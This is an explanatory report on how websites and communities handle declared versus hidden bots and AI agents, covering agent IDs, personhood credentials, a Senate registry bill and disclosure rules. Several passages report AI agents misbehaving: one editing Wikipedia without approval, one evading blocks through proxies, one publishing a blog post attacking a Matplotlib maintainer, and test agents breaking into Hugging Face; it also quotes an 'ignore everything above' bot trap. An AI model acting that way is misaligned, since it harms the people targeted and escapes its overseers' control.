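Alissa Cooper asked at the November meeting whether sites really care about a bot's identity or only use it as a proxy for behaviour. Eric Rescorla wanted the group to work on protecting sites from heavy traffic instead of helping them discriminate between bots. The scheme that Rescorla and Barnes have since proposed, Anonymous Bot Authentication, works as follows:

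1. An operator registers its bot with an "anchor", an organisation that vets bots under a published policy. The policy might require a registered company or a $100 fee.
2. The anchor gives the bot an endorsement, which is a signed digital document.
3. On its first visit to a site, the bot proves that it has a valid endorsement without showing the document. This technique, a zero-knowledge proof, tells the site which anchor vetted the bot and that the bot hasn't already used its endorsement there during the current period.
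4. The site gives the bot a credential that is good for a certain number of requests.

The site can't tell which of an anchor's bots is visiting, or whether two visits came from the same bot, even if the site's own network company acts as the anchor. The site may still recognise a bot in other ways, such as by its internet address. The table compares what the two schemes allow.

| What a site wants to do | Signed requests | Anonymous credentials |
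|---|---|---|
| Limit how much each bot fetches | Yes | Yes |
| Admit only bots that meet some condition | Yes | Yes, if an anchor checks it |
| Admit or refuse a particular bot | Yes | No |
| Check how one bot behaves over time | Yes | No |
| Match a bot to its name in robots.txt | Yes, if its key page represents a domain | No |

The rate limits are weak if vetting lets one operator register many bots. If a site allows each bot 1,000 requests a day and an endorsement costs $100, an operator that wants 50,000 requests a day can register 50 bots for $5,000. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge this problem and say their draft has not yet had much security analysis.

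The scheme also needs gatekeepers, since someone has to run the anchors. sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) summarises Cloudflare's argument that a system for limiting requests can be any two of decentralised, anonymous and accountable, but not all three. Anonymous Bot Authentication keeps bots anonymous and somewhat accountable by relying on anchors, ideally a small number of them. The IETF group is taking the proposal seriously enough to give it 40 minutes on its July 2026 agenda, the same as signed requests.

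For an operator, the main attraction of anonymity is that a site can't single out its bot. Suppose an anchor has vetted 100 bots. A shop gains 1 from each visit by 90 of them and loses 5 from each visit by the other ten, which compare its prices with its rivals'. If every bot signs, the shop admits the 90 and refuses the ten, which then have a reason to hide that they are automated. If the bots are anonymous and each visits once, the shop has to admit all of them or none. Admitting them all is worth 90 − 50 = 40, so the shop does, and the price-comparison bots get in without hiding.

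This could fail if bots can choose between the two schemes. Suppose 60 of the welcome bots sign, perhaps to get higher rate limits. The anonymous group is then worth 30 − 50 = −20 to the shop, so the shop refuses it. The remaining 30 welcome bots now have to sign too, which leaves only the ten price-comparison bots in the anonymous group, with as much reason to hide as before.

But the shop's calculation also depends on what the unwelcome bots do after it refuses them. If all ten come back in disguise and the shop can't detect them, it loses the 50 anyway. Admitting the anonymous group would then gain the shop 30 from the welcome bots and let it at least limit how many pages the unwelcome ones fetch. Anonymous credentials are therefore most useful to sites that struggle to keep hidden bots out.

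## Agent IDs, a federal registry and proof of being human

Agent IDs, like signed requests, are worth having only if agents without them are treated worse, and proponents of the IDs expect websites and businesses to restrict agents that lack them. Senator Mark Warner's bill for a federal registry would instead give registered agents a legal right to use large platforms. Personhood credentials let people prove that they are human without revealing who they are, which makes anyone without a credential seem more likely to be a machine.

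### What an agent ID would contain

A signed request doesn't tell a site what that particular agent has done before. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose an ID for each "instance" of an AI system, which roughly means a single chat session or run of an agent. The ID would combine a unique string with information about the instance, such as

- documentation of the underlying system,
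- past incidents and safety certifications, and
- the IDs of any agents that created it or that it created.

The company that runs the agent for its users, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, would issue the ID. It could sign the ID to prevent forgery and send it with each request to a website.

Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent creates sub-agents at several companies to make scam calls. The phone service records each sub-agent's ID. When victims complain, the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. The scammer could avoid being traced by choosing companies that don't issue IDs or by running the agents independently, so the phone service might have to refuse agents without IDs.

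### Why an operator would adopt one

Chan and colleagues expect other parties to put agents without IDs at a disadvantage. Governments could require IDs for large financial transactions. Websites could limit how many requests an agent without an ID can make, and large companies could avoid dealing with such agents. Personal assistants could reject them, much as browsers warn users about websites without a valid HTTPS certificate, which verifies a site's address.

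HTTPS became normal without central enforcement, which is an encouraging precedent for agent IDs. But a browser can always check whether a website has a certificate, whereas a website often can't detect that a visitor is an agent. Websites also risked little by getting a certificate, while an agent that identifies itself may be turned away.

Chan and colleagues suggest that, as an interim measure, visitors who fail a CAPTCHA or similar test should have to show an ID or accept restrictions. A follow-up, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), still lists how to enforce the use of IDs as an open question. It raises the possibility of making agents use separate channels from other traffic.

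### How many sites have to demand an ID

Suppose an agent visits 100 sites, each worth 1 to its operator, and an ID costs 10. A share s of the sites refuse any agent they recognise that has no ID, and q is the chance that a site recognises the agent without one. If the agent shows its ID only when a site demands it, getting one pays when

100sq > 10

The agent may not have that choice. If its operator sends the ID with every request, sites that refuse agents receive it too. Suppose 15% of the sites that don't demand IDs refuse every visitor they can identify as an agent. The table shows the share of sites that must demand an ID before getting one is worthwhile.

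| Chance that a site recognises the agent (q) | ID shown only on demand | ID sent with every request |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% | 30% |
| 20% | 50% | 69% |
| 5% | never pays | never pays |

In the last row, the ID isn't worth getting even if every site requires one, because 95 of the 100 sites let the agent in without detecting that it is automated. Better detection would encourage adoption more here than persuading more sites to require IDs.

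Sites also have a reason to wait before demanding IDs. The shop in the earlier example gains 1 from each of 90 welcome agents and loses 5 from each of ten unwelcome ones, so admitting them all gives it a net gain of 40. If the shop can recognise agents and only the welcome ones can get IDs, it does better by demanding an ID once more than 40 of the 90 have one. Until then, it does better by not asking, so operators have little reason to get IDs.

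The shop loses less business by limiting agents without IDs than by refusing them. Chan and colleagues recommend such limits, along with trials of IDs in high-stakes uses such as payments. A law requiring IDs for large payments could solve the waiting problem, because every bank it covered would have to start asking for them at the same time.

### Warner's registry

Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists no other sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Like the House bill against stealth bots, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

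The June discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2026) would require platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers to provide an interface for agents that act for users. An agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before using the interface. The FTC could let providers register by attesting to their own compliance, and would have 180 days to evaluate each registration. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the same basic arrangement in the bill as introduced.

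The draft also imposes duties like those of a trustee, which users can't waive. An agent must

- protect the user's data and not use it for advertising, profiling or sale,
- follow the user's directions and not profit at the user's expense,
- act as carefully as an ordinarily prudent person would,
- keep real-time records of its actions, and
- not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's express permission.

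In return, the agent could use the platform "on the same terms as a user". The platform could charge for heavy use and set security standards, but its fees would have to reflect its costs and risks. If it refused an agent on security grounds, it would have to report the refusal to the FTC and give the provider 14 days to fix the problem. The provider could appeal.

In Tech Policy Press's example, an Amazon customer could appoint her own agent to manage purchases. If she chose Amazon's Alexa instead, it would have to serve her interests, not Amazon's. Amazon could therefore no longer turn away a registered version of Comet's assistant just because it disliked shopping agents.

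Platforms could refuse agents whose providers hadn't registered. But Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't address agents that control the user's own browser, as Comet's assistant does. The draft also defines covered agents as those that deal with platforms in a "transparent" manner, so the duties may not apply to hidden agents.

A registered provider would risk larger fines, because the FTC would have to count each affected user as a separate violation. At $53,000 per violation, the maximum in the House's stealth-bot bill, a breach affecting 1,000 users could cost the provider $53 million.

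Suppose hidden access to a platform is worth 100 to an operator, and registered access is worth 75 after paperwork, legal risk and lost advertising income. If hiding costs nothing and carries no fine, registering is the better choice once the detection probability reaches 25%. If detection is only 5%, a fine of 400 would be enough, but it would have to be 1,900 if the platform blocked declared agents. Warner's bill and the House's stealth-bot bill would therefore work better together than either alone.

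Platforms can reasonably object that they would have to admit software they don't trust. On the day Warner introduced the bill, OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine says the incident does not settle how much mandatory access would increase a platform's risk of being attacked.

### When people can prove that they are human

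Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, describe a credential that works as follows:

1. A person enrols with an issuer, such as a government, which checks that they are real and don't already have a credential from it. The check depends on something offline, such as a passport or a visit in person.
2. The person keeps the credential on their own device.
3. When a site asks, the device proves that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one.
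4. The site knows the person by a pseudonym that works only there. It can limit each person to one account, but neither the issuer nor other sites can trace what they do.

An undeclared bot can blend in with the many humans who also don't say what they are. If most humans prove that they are human, the visitors who don't are mostly bots, and a site no longer needs bots to declare themselves. The table shows this for a site with 600 human visitors and 400 bots, where no bot has a credential.

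| Share of humans who prove it | Humans who don't | Bots among visitors without proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 | 40% |
| 1% | 594 | 40% |
| 50% | 300 | 57% |
| 90% | 60 | 87% |
| 99% | 6 | 99% |

For a bot without a credential, H falls towards D in the inequality, because the site treats it the same whether or not it declares. The operator then gains almost nothing by hiding, even without a fine. But D doesn't rise. If the site refuses everyone without proof, the operator has to stay away or get a person's credential.

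This arrangement puts most of the burden on people, who have to enrol and then repeatedly prove they are human. At 50% adoption, a site that refused everyone without proof would lose half its human visitors.

### World ID in late 2026

World, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, runs the best-known scheme. It had 6 million sign-ups in July 2024 and about 17.9 million by April 2026. Only about 1.1 million of those were in North America, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). That is well under 1% of the region's population, so on an ordinary American website, a visitor's lack of a World ID is almost no evidence that the visitor is automated.

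Users can verify themselves with a selfie, a government ID or an iris scan at one of World's "orbs", and each company decides which level it requires. The choice matters, because Adler and colleagues warn that AI can increasingly fake selfies and identity documents. (Several of them worked at OpenAI, and they thank an employee of World's developer for his contributions, but they say the paper doesn't endorse any particular system.)

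In October 2026 World announced that Zoom, Bain Capital and VanEck were adopting its technology. According to *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026), verified Zoom participants get a blue badge, and companies can require it only for sensitive calls. The financial firms will keep orbs in their offices so employees can enrol there.

An employer can avoid the problem of low adoption by enrolling all its staff. A supposed colleague who joins a call without a badge is then suspicious, even if hardly anyone outside the firm has one. A public website can't enrol its visitors in this way. Governments might have more success by building on documents that people already hold. British Columbia was issuing a similar credential when Adler and colleagues wrote.

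### Letting a person vouch for an agent

Adler and colleagues also want people to be able to vouch for their agents. An agent would show that a real person vouches for it, without naming them. If the agent misbehaved, the site could suspend that person's ability to vouch for agents there. Agents that no one vouches for might then look suspect, which fits a theorem in economics about how people interpret silence.

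World already offers something similar. Its AgentKit lets a verified person delegate their World ID to an agent, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. The news site Unchained reports that users can link agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World's October launch for banks also included agent verification.

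Vouching gives an operator a reason to declare an agent. A ticket seller that fears scalpers might refuse unknown agents but sell two tickets to each person's agent, since a scalper with 1,000 agents would still count as one customer. This raises D without requiring the site to know who the customer is or which company made the agent.

However, the penalty for misconduct is limited. Sites can't link a person's pseudonyms, so a suspension from one site doesn't affect the person elsewhere. If access to a marketplace is worth $50 to someone and a fraud there would earn $300, the threat of suspension alone won't stop them. They may also be able to return with a credential from another issuer. Someone who has lost money to the agent still doesn't know whom to sue. An agent ID linked to its user could help them find out.

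### Lent, rented and stolen credentials

A personhood credential proves only that a person enrolled, so its holder can open an account and hand it to a bot. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people pass the check on behalf of bots, if sites don't limit how often each credential can be used. They also recommend that credentials expire or that holders regularly re-authenticate, which makes a stolen or rented credential less useful.

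Suppose renting a credential costs $5 a month. An operator would pay $50,000 a month for 10,000 fake accounts on a site that allows one per person, but only $5 a month for a single hidden sales chatbot. Personhood credentials can therefore make mass manipulation expensive, but they would barely change the cost of concealment, c, for a loan bot like the one that sold so well in 2019.

People could lend agent IDs too. Chan and colleagues suggest that users may hesitate to lend theirs, because a borrower could damage the ID's reputation. This is less of a deterrent if the user can get a new ID by starting a new session, unless the incident record follows the user. An agent with a valid ID can also buy something and pass it on, just as an adult can buy alcohol for a teenager.

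A registered provider could let an unregistered company use its access. Warner's draft would allow this only with the user's permission, and the unregistered company would have the same duties as the provider. The FTC could deregister a provider that broke the rules, but self-attestation might let the people behind it return under a new company name and operate for months before the FTC evaluated them.

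### Who is left out, and who can watch

Adler and colleagues cite estimates that about 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. If personhood credentials depend on government papers, many of these people will look like bots to sites that rely on the credentials, as will people who distrust the system or struggle with the technology. Adler and colleagues suggest making the credentials optional and using them for extra features rather than basic access, but this also weakens the pressure on hidden bots to declare themselves.

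The main risk of agent IDs is that they could exclude people who run agents on their own computers, because no company would issue IDs for those agents. Chan and colleagues propose a free automated service to issue IDs, like Let's Encrypt, which made HTTPS certificates easy to get. Warner's draft treats a person who runs their own agent as a provider, so they would have to register and accept the same duties as a company. Self-attestation would make this easier, but a hobbyist may still prefer to let the agent use an ordinary browser.

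Agent IDs pose the greatest privacy risk of the three. Sites could use them to track an agent as cookies track a browser, and a long-running agent's activity can reveal a lot about its user. A hacker or a government could also obtain the operator's records of which ID belongs to whom. Warner's draft bans the sale of users' data, but it also requires real-time records, which would be sensitive too. Users could have those records deleted.

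Personhood credentials are designed to prevent tracking, but a company can use them to ask for more than proof of being human. Zoom's badge also confirms that participants are who they say they are, according to Nusca. That helps catch an impostor on a call about a bank transfer, but a whistleblower who only wanted to show that they weren't a bot would lose their anonymity.

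## Wikipedia, Bluesky and open-source projects: how communities treat declared bots

Wikipedia has worked with bots since 2002, and it gives approved bots privileges that undeclared bots don't get, so bots that do routine maintenance have an incentive to declare. Language-model agents that write articles don't have this incentive, because editors block them whether or not they declare. Open-source software projects vary more. Many accept code written with AI as long as contributors disclose it, but contributors often don't, and declared agents seem to get less of their code accepted than undeclared ones.

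### Wikipedia's bot policy

Under Wikipedia's bot policy, an operator needs approval for each task before the bot starts work. The operator publishes a request describing what the bot will do, and other editors can comment. The Bot Approvals Group, a panel of technically experienced volunteers, usually authorises a short supervised trial before it decides. The task has to be harmless and useful, and the community has to want it done.

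The bot needs its own account, usually with a name ending in "Bot", and a user page that identifies the operator's account and describes the task. An approved bot has therefore declared that it is automated, who runs it and what it is for. The operator is responsible for repairing any damage the bot causes.

In return, the account receives a "bot flag". The flag lifts some of the software's technical limits and hides the bot's edits from the default list of recent changes. Flagged bots can also edit faster, normally up to 20 times a minute, whereas unflagged bots should go more slowly because their edits clutter other editors' watchlists. Any administrator can block an unapproved bot without warning, and its operator may face sanctions too.

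Suppose a hidden bot has to slow down to two edits a minute to pass as a person, while an approved bot can make 20. The approved bot gets ten times as much done, so D is larger than H in the inequality, and the operator would declare the bot even if nobody ever blocked hidden ones. Only an operator whose task the community has refused, or would refuse, has much reason to hide the bot.

These privileges come with approval, however. A bot that declares itself without approval gets none of them and is easier to block.

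### Language-model agents on Wikipedia

According to *TomWikiAssist*, a blog post by The Wikipedian, the AI agent TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia in the first week of March 2026 and created several articles. Volunteers recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The agent then replied that it was built on Anthropic's Claude and ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a model act without supervision. It put a notice on its user page, and an editor blocked the account.

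TomWikiAssist (2026), in *The Interrogation*, a post on the agent's own blog, called the block for lack of approval "Fair". But an application for approval would probably have failed, because the bot policy generally rules out unsupervised edits that require judgement, and Wikipedia already prohibited using language models to write new articles from scratch. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports that editors extended the ban to existing articles later that month. People may still use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing.

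The agent ran into further trouble because it disclosed more than the fact that it was automated. After it named its model, an editor posted a string of characters designed to make Claude-based systems stop responding. The Wikipedian reports that the string stopped the agent the first time but not the second, apparently because the operator had changed the code in between. The agent also gave what it said was its operator's full name, which may have violated Wikipedia's rule against revealing people's identities.

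On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had edited a range of articles through residential proxies, ignored warnings and never identified itself. An administrator blocked it too. If an agent will be blocked whether or not it declares itself, its operator cares about how long it can edit first. TomWikiAssist edited for several days before it declared itself, and would probably have had less time if it had done so in its first edit.

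One editor bet that anyone in the discussion could build an agent that edits Wikipedia undetected. If that is right, the ban mainly stops agents that announce themselves or write badly. The bot flag gives an agent that writes one article at a time little reason to declare itself, because such an agent has little use for the extra speed. Wikipedia could instead give declared agents a page for proposing corrections, but volunteers would have to check them.

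### Sites with no way to declare

The self-described agent whose emails Schneier published complained that there is "no channel for a bot that wants to be labelled". The emails are one unverified sender's account, but the obstacles they list are ordinary. The sender reported CAPTCHAs on Mastodon and most servers of Lemmy, a network of independently run discussion forums. It also said that GitHub and Hacker News refused its data-centre address, and that one Lemmy server deleted a post because the account was less than a week old.

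None of these filters uses what a visitor says about itself, so a person with a new account and a data-centre address could have had much the same experience. The ways around the filters, such as using a home internet address, all involve looking more like a person.

A few Lemmy servers ask bots to identify themselves, but only to reject them. According to the second email, 257 of the 477 servers that responded to a survey require new members to write an application, and eight of those forms contain instructions meant for bots. The form for lemmy.ml, the largest server, includes an instruction for bots to ignore everything above it and give the answer to 24+24. An agent that obeys reveals that it is automated and will presumably not get an account.

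Libera.Chat, a chat network popular with open-source projects, bans agent software that could in theory "wander", even if the agent is declared. The network's minutes, *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026), reaffirm the ban and cite earlier agents that had caused trouble for their administrators.

### Labels on Bluesky

On the social network Bluesky, independent services can label accounts, and users can filter out accounts with those labels. Agents can also label themselves. The main critic of this system in the sources here is astral100, a self-declared AI agent that carries such a label and writes about the design of a labelling service. Its posts are opinion pieces, and it has a stake in how people treat labelled agents.

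It argues that self-labelling works best on the agents that least need it. Operators who care about transparency label their agents, while spam rings and state influence campaigns don't, because they depend on passing as human. Widespread honest labelling may even help them, since people may start to assume that unlabelled accounts are human. Personhood credentials would have the opposite effect, because an account without one would look suspicious.

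astral100 (2026), in *The Labeler as Mechanism Design*, describes a labelling service that looks for hidden bots using 11 signals, including the timing and content of posts. The post puts the chance of detection at over 90% for bots that post on a schedule, 70% for accounts that farm engagement and perhaps 10% for agents that hold conversations. It gives no data for these figures, so they are best treated as guesses. A hidden agent that the service catches receives a warning label, which expires after seven days and doesn't restrict the account.

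On those terms, an agent could do better by hiding even if the service always caught it. Suppose a bot label reduces an account's audience by a tenth. A declared agent has the smaller audience every day, while a hidden agent that is caught once a month has it for seven days in 30. If the chance of being caught each month is 10%, the hidden agent has the smaller audience for less than one day a month on average.

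A longer-lasting label would reduce this advantage, but it would do more harm to people mislabelled as bots, and the service treats such mistakes as worse than missing a bot. The post therefore favours rewards, such as a badge for verified agents and priority in curated feeds. In its other post, astral100 warns against restricting declared agents more than undeclared ones. Better treatment could persuade operators of useful conversational agents to declare them, provided enough people want to follow such agents. It would not persuade influence campaigns to declare their accounts, which are worthless once people know what they are.

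### What open-source projects require

Open-source projects let outsiders propose changes to their code, called pull requests. Maintainers, who are often volunteers, review each request and merge or reject it. Most disclosure rules in these projects apply to people who use AI to write code, though some cover agents that submit code on their own.

Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 AI policies, mostly from very popular projects. They found that 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. Disclosure is compulsory in 48.8%. What an honest contributor can expect differs a lot between projects:

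- Zig, a programming language, and yt-dlp, a video downloader, refuse all AI-generated contributions, so declaring means rejection.
- Deno, which runs JavaScript programs, requires disclosure and promises no penalty for using AI, but rejects pull requests when it suspects undisclosed use.
- Requests, a Python library, accepts AI-assisted code but tells contributors to remove any tag that credits a model as co-author.

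Deno's rule is closest to being incentive-compatible, because it penalises concealment but not declared contributions. Its weakness is that suspicion is enough to trigger it, so it will sometimes penalise people who wrote every line themselves.

The rule at Requests is meant to make a person take "full ownership of every line". The Linux kernel project recently stopped requiring contributors to name the model they used, to avoid advertising proprietary software. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of projects' written instructions to agents, found that among projects with rules for commit messages (the notes attached to code changes), 7.4% prohibit crediting AI there and 3.5% require it. An agent that does not declare itself in a project's commit history may therefore be following the project's instructions.

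Many projects that accept AI assistance still ban autonomous agents. Hora and colleagues counted 26 such bans. DSPy, a library for building AI programs, tells agents that read its policy to have their users submit the contribution instead. Operators can easily comply by submitting the agent's code under their own name, which gives the project a person to question about it.

### The Matplotlib dispute

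In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) reports that the maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed the pull request and the agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent wasn't well hidden. Its profile hinted at OpenClaw, and a commenter on Shambaugh's blog recalls Shambaugh citing the agent's website, which said it was not a real person.

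In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh writes that Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions, to limit the burden on its volunteers. It had also set this task aside for beginners. He says he spent longer describing and testing the improvement than it would have taken to make it, so that a newcomer could learn from the work. He considers this effort wasted on an agent.

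The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worthwhile, so the agent lost nothing by being recognisable. Another commenter argued that Shambaugh should have rejected the code for its fragility rather than because of who submitted it. That would have treated declared and hidden agents alike, but someone would have had to assess the code first, and Matplotlib's rule is meant to save that work.

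Shambaugh knew that the contributor was an agent, but not who was responsible for it. According to Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, its operator later came forward anonymously and said they had supervised it very little. An operator who stays anonymous has little reputation to lose if the agent misbehaves, so maintainers have reason to be wary even of agents that declare they are automated.

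### What reviewing costs, and what disclosure adds

The maintainers' general complaint is that AI has made code much easier to write but no easier to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which surveyed 239 software practitioners, describes an implicit contract in which contributors make their changes easy to review and reviewers give them scarce attention in return. A contributor who submits unread AI output breaks that contract, and admitting it doesn't save the reviewer any time. Automated tests don't solve this either, since most AI pull requests to OpenStreetMap's website project pass them, as Norman (2026) notes in *How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs?*

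Disclosure can still help reviewers decide what to check most closely. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) quotes the policy of Spec Kit, a GitHub project, which says that without disclosure it is difficult "to determine how much scrutiny to apply". This is reasonable, but extra scrutiny is also a drawback of declaring, and the same study notes that contributors may worry about being treated differently.

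Few open-source contributors who use AI disclose it. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) looked at eight mainstream scientific Python projects, all of which ask contributors to disclose AI use. In the median project, only 4.56% of pull requests in 2026 included a disclosure. The true share of AI-assisted contributions is unknown but probably much higher.

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) examined 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", meaning low-value AI output. Contributors disclosed AI use at the start in 13.9% of cases and after a maintainer asked in another 1.6%. Maintainers merged fewer than 1% of these pull requests. Good contributions that disclosed AI use would not have been in the sample, so these figures don't show that disclosure is useless. In 117 cases, one of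 the maintainer's stated reasons was that the work looked AI-generated, so some people may have been wrongly accused.

### Whether declared contributions fare worse

The most direct comparison is in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026). It covers code for setting up servers and networks, and separates agents that disclosed that they were AI from "silent" ones.

| Contributor | Pull requests | Merged | Difference from humans in the same project |
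|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 199,343 | 78.9% | – |
| Silent agent | 27,842 | 87.4% | −4.0 points |
| Disclosed agent | 10,779 | 76.3% | −10.4 points |

Silent agents have the highest merge rate overall, probably because many of them work in projects that merge almost everything. Within the same project, their rate is slightly lower than people's, and the rate for disclosed agents is lower still, by 6.4 points. The label may explain only part of that gap. An operator who is also a maintainer can merge an agent's work without telling anyone how it was written, and disclosed agents may attempt harder tasks.

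If the label does explain the gap, declaring reduces an agent's success rate much less here than in the loan-renewal trial of Luo and colleagues. If the human rate is 78.9%, a silent agent would get about 75% of its pull requests merged and a disclosed one 68.5%. Under a rule like Deno's, declaring would be the better choice once maintainers caught and rejected one in eleven of the silent contributions they now accept.

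The gap may also shrink as reviewers get used to AI. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review four pieces of code with randomly varied labels. Saying that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to how reviewers rated the code or its author, though some reviewers may have missed the label. Almost all the reviewers used AI to write code themselves. In an earlier study at a Chinese technology company, which Butler and colleagues summarise, reviewers rated AI-assisted engineers 9% less competent, but the effect came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI.

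Both experiments presented AI as a person's tool, and autonomous agents may face more resistance. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared fixes for slow code and found that someone other than the author approved 35% of agents' fixes and 53% of humans' fixes. About 95% of the approved fixes in each group were merged. The difference in approvals could reflect the quality of the fixes as well as reviewers' attitudes.

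### Limiting volume without penalizing declaration

A project can protect its reviewers by limiting how much each contributor submits. Kilo Code, an AI coding tool, asks contributors to keep no more than three pull requests open at a time, whether or not they use AI. Hora and colleagues found only three limits of this kind. Suppose an agent could submit 20 pull requests a month. The table shows how many it could submit under different rules if it has one account and maintainers don't detect it when it hides that it is automated.

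| Monthly rule | Declared agent | Hidden agent |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 20 | 20 |
| Three per contributor | 3 | 3 |
| Three per declared agent, no limit for others | 3 | 20 |
| No agents allowed | 0 | 20 |
| Ten per declared agent, three for others | 10 | 3 |

If a project limits everyone to three submissions, an agent that would otherwise make 20 submits less, but its operator has no reason to hide that it is automated. If the limit applies only to declared agents, hiding allows 17 extra submissions. A project could instead give declared agents a higher limit than undeclared ones, such as ten submissions, much as Wikipedia lets approved bots edit faster than unflagged ones. It could reserve the higher limit for agents whose earlier work was good, so that it doesn't invite ten bad submissions from every newcomer.

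Limits per contributor help less when the work comes from many accounts. The 1,786 slop pull requests that Raskin and colleagues studied came from 1,074 authors, most of whom had submitted only one. Even a lifetime limit of one each would have stopped only 712 of them, or about 40%, and contributors could easily have evaded it with new accounts.

Projects can ask every contributor for evidence that a change works. Refined GitHub, a browser extension, uses a bot to close pull requests that lack proof of testing, such as a screenshot. This check takes little of the maintainers' time and applies whether or not contributors admit to using AI. An agent may be able to fake a screenshot, whether or not it has declared itself.

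## What formal models say about penalties, rewards and concealment

The inequality treats the values of declaring and hiding, D and H, as fixed. In practice, these values depend on what people infer from silence, how much operators spend on disguise, and what the party that sets the penalty wants. Economists have modelled all three. In the simplest model, everyone reveals the truth without a law requiring it, but for bots this would require humans to prove that they are human. If humans can't do that, a higher fine may lead operators to buy better disguises, and a platform that sets its own penalties may earn more by not penalising concealment.

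### Why silence should count as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box has room for up to 100 apples, but only the seller knows how many are inside. The seller can say as much or as little as they like but can't lie, because anyone can count the apples after the sale. The reasoning then goes like this:

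1. A seller with 100 apples says so, because buyers would pay less for an unlabelled box.
2. Buyers conclude that an unlabelled box holds at most 99 apples, so a seller with 99 also gains by saying so.
3. The same applies to 98, 97 and so on, until only a seller with an empty box has no reason to label it.

Vague claims don't help the seller either. Buyers take "at least six apples" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. The seller therefore reveals everything, even without competitors or repeat customers.

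Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who may withhold pieces of data about a product but not misreport them. If communication is free and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer's best strategy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that anything the salesman withholds is very bad news. The salesman then does best to disclose everything.

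Economists call this process unravelling. Grossman distinguishes laws that require disclosure from laws that ban lying, and in his example a ban on lying is enough. If unravelling worked for bots, there would be little need to require them to declare that they are automated.

### Why bots can stay silent

Unravelling starts with those who have the most favourable information to disclose, and on most websites those are the humans. Suppose a site has 800 human visitors and 200 bots. It offers each visitor service worth what it expects that visitor to bring in, which is 10 for a human and 2 for a bot. If nobody can prove what they are, every visitor who doesn't declare gets the average, 8.4. A bot that declares gets only 2, so it stays silent.

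Now suppose humans can prove that they are human at no cost, for example with personhood credentials. At first, each gains 1.6 by doing so. Once half of them have done it, the average for silent visitors drops to 7.3, which gives the other humans a stronger reason to do the same. Eventually only the bots are silent, and they get 2 whether they declare or not.

If the proof costs something, humans may never start getting it. At a cost of 2, the first human to get it would lose out, because it would gain them only 1.6. But if all the other humans already had it, the site would treat anyone without it as a bot. Getting the proof would then gain a human 8, because they would be worth 10 instead of 2. The site could remain in either situation indefinitely.

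Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied why company managers often keep forecasts to themselves even when publishing them would not hurt the business. If investors think a manager may have no forecast, they can't tell whether silence means bad news or no news, so managers with bad news can safely say nothing. Similarly, when some humans have no credential, bots can stay silent without being identified. The scepticism of Milgrom's buyer doesn't help here, because a bot's silence looks exactly like a person's.

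Some bots gain by declaring what they are. A search crawler that brings a site many readers might be worth 20 to the site, well above the 8.4 for a silent visitor, so its operator benefits from proving whose crawler it is. A shopping agent worth 6 is better than the average bot but would still lose 2.4 by declaring. Unravelling therefore extends only to bots that a site values more than its average silent visitor. This fits the history of web crawlers, which search engines named for decades without any legal duty to do so.

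Grossman's distinction also suggests a different kind of law, one that forbids bots to claim to be human but otherwise lets them stay silent. If operators obeyed, shops with human staff could advertise the fact, and customers would start to suspect that any chat without such a claim was automated. An inspector could test for violations by asking a bot whether it is human. The ban would do nothing about browsing agents, because people don't normally tell a server that they are human.

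When buyers can't check a product's quality, sellers in Grossman's model can guarantee an outcome instead, such as that a car won't break down. The guarantee costs the seller of a bad car more, so a refusal to offer it suggests that the car is bad. A shop could similarly promise a refund to anyone who turns out to have been talking to a bot. But a shop that hides a bot would pay out much in refunds only if customers often found out, so the promise's effect depends on the detection probability, q, just as a fine's does.

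### Higher fines and better disguises

An authority should set the highest fine it can and look for offenders less often, according to an argument that *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) traces to the economist Gary Becker. Catching offenders is expensive, while raising a fine costs almost nothing, so the authority can save money while keeping the average penalty the same.

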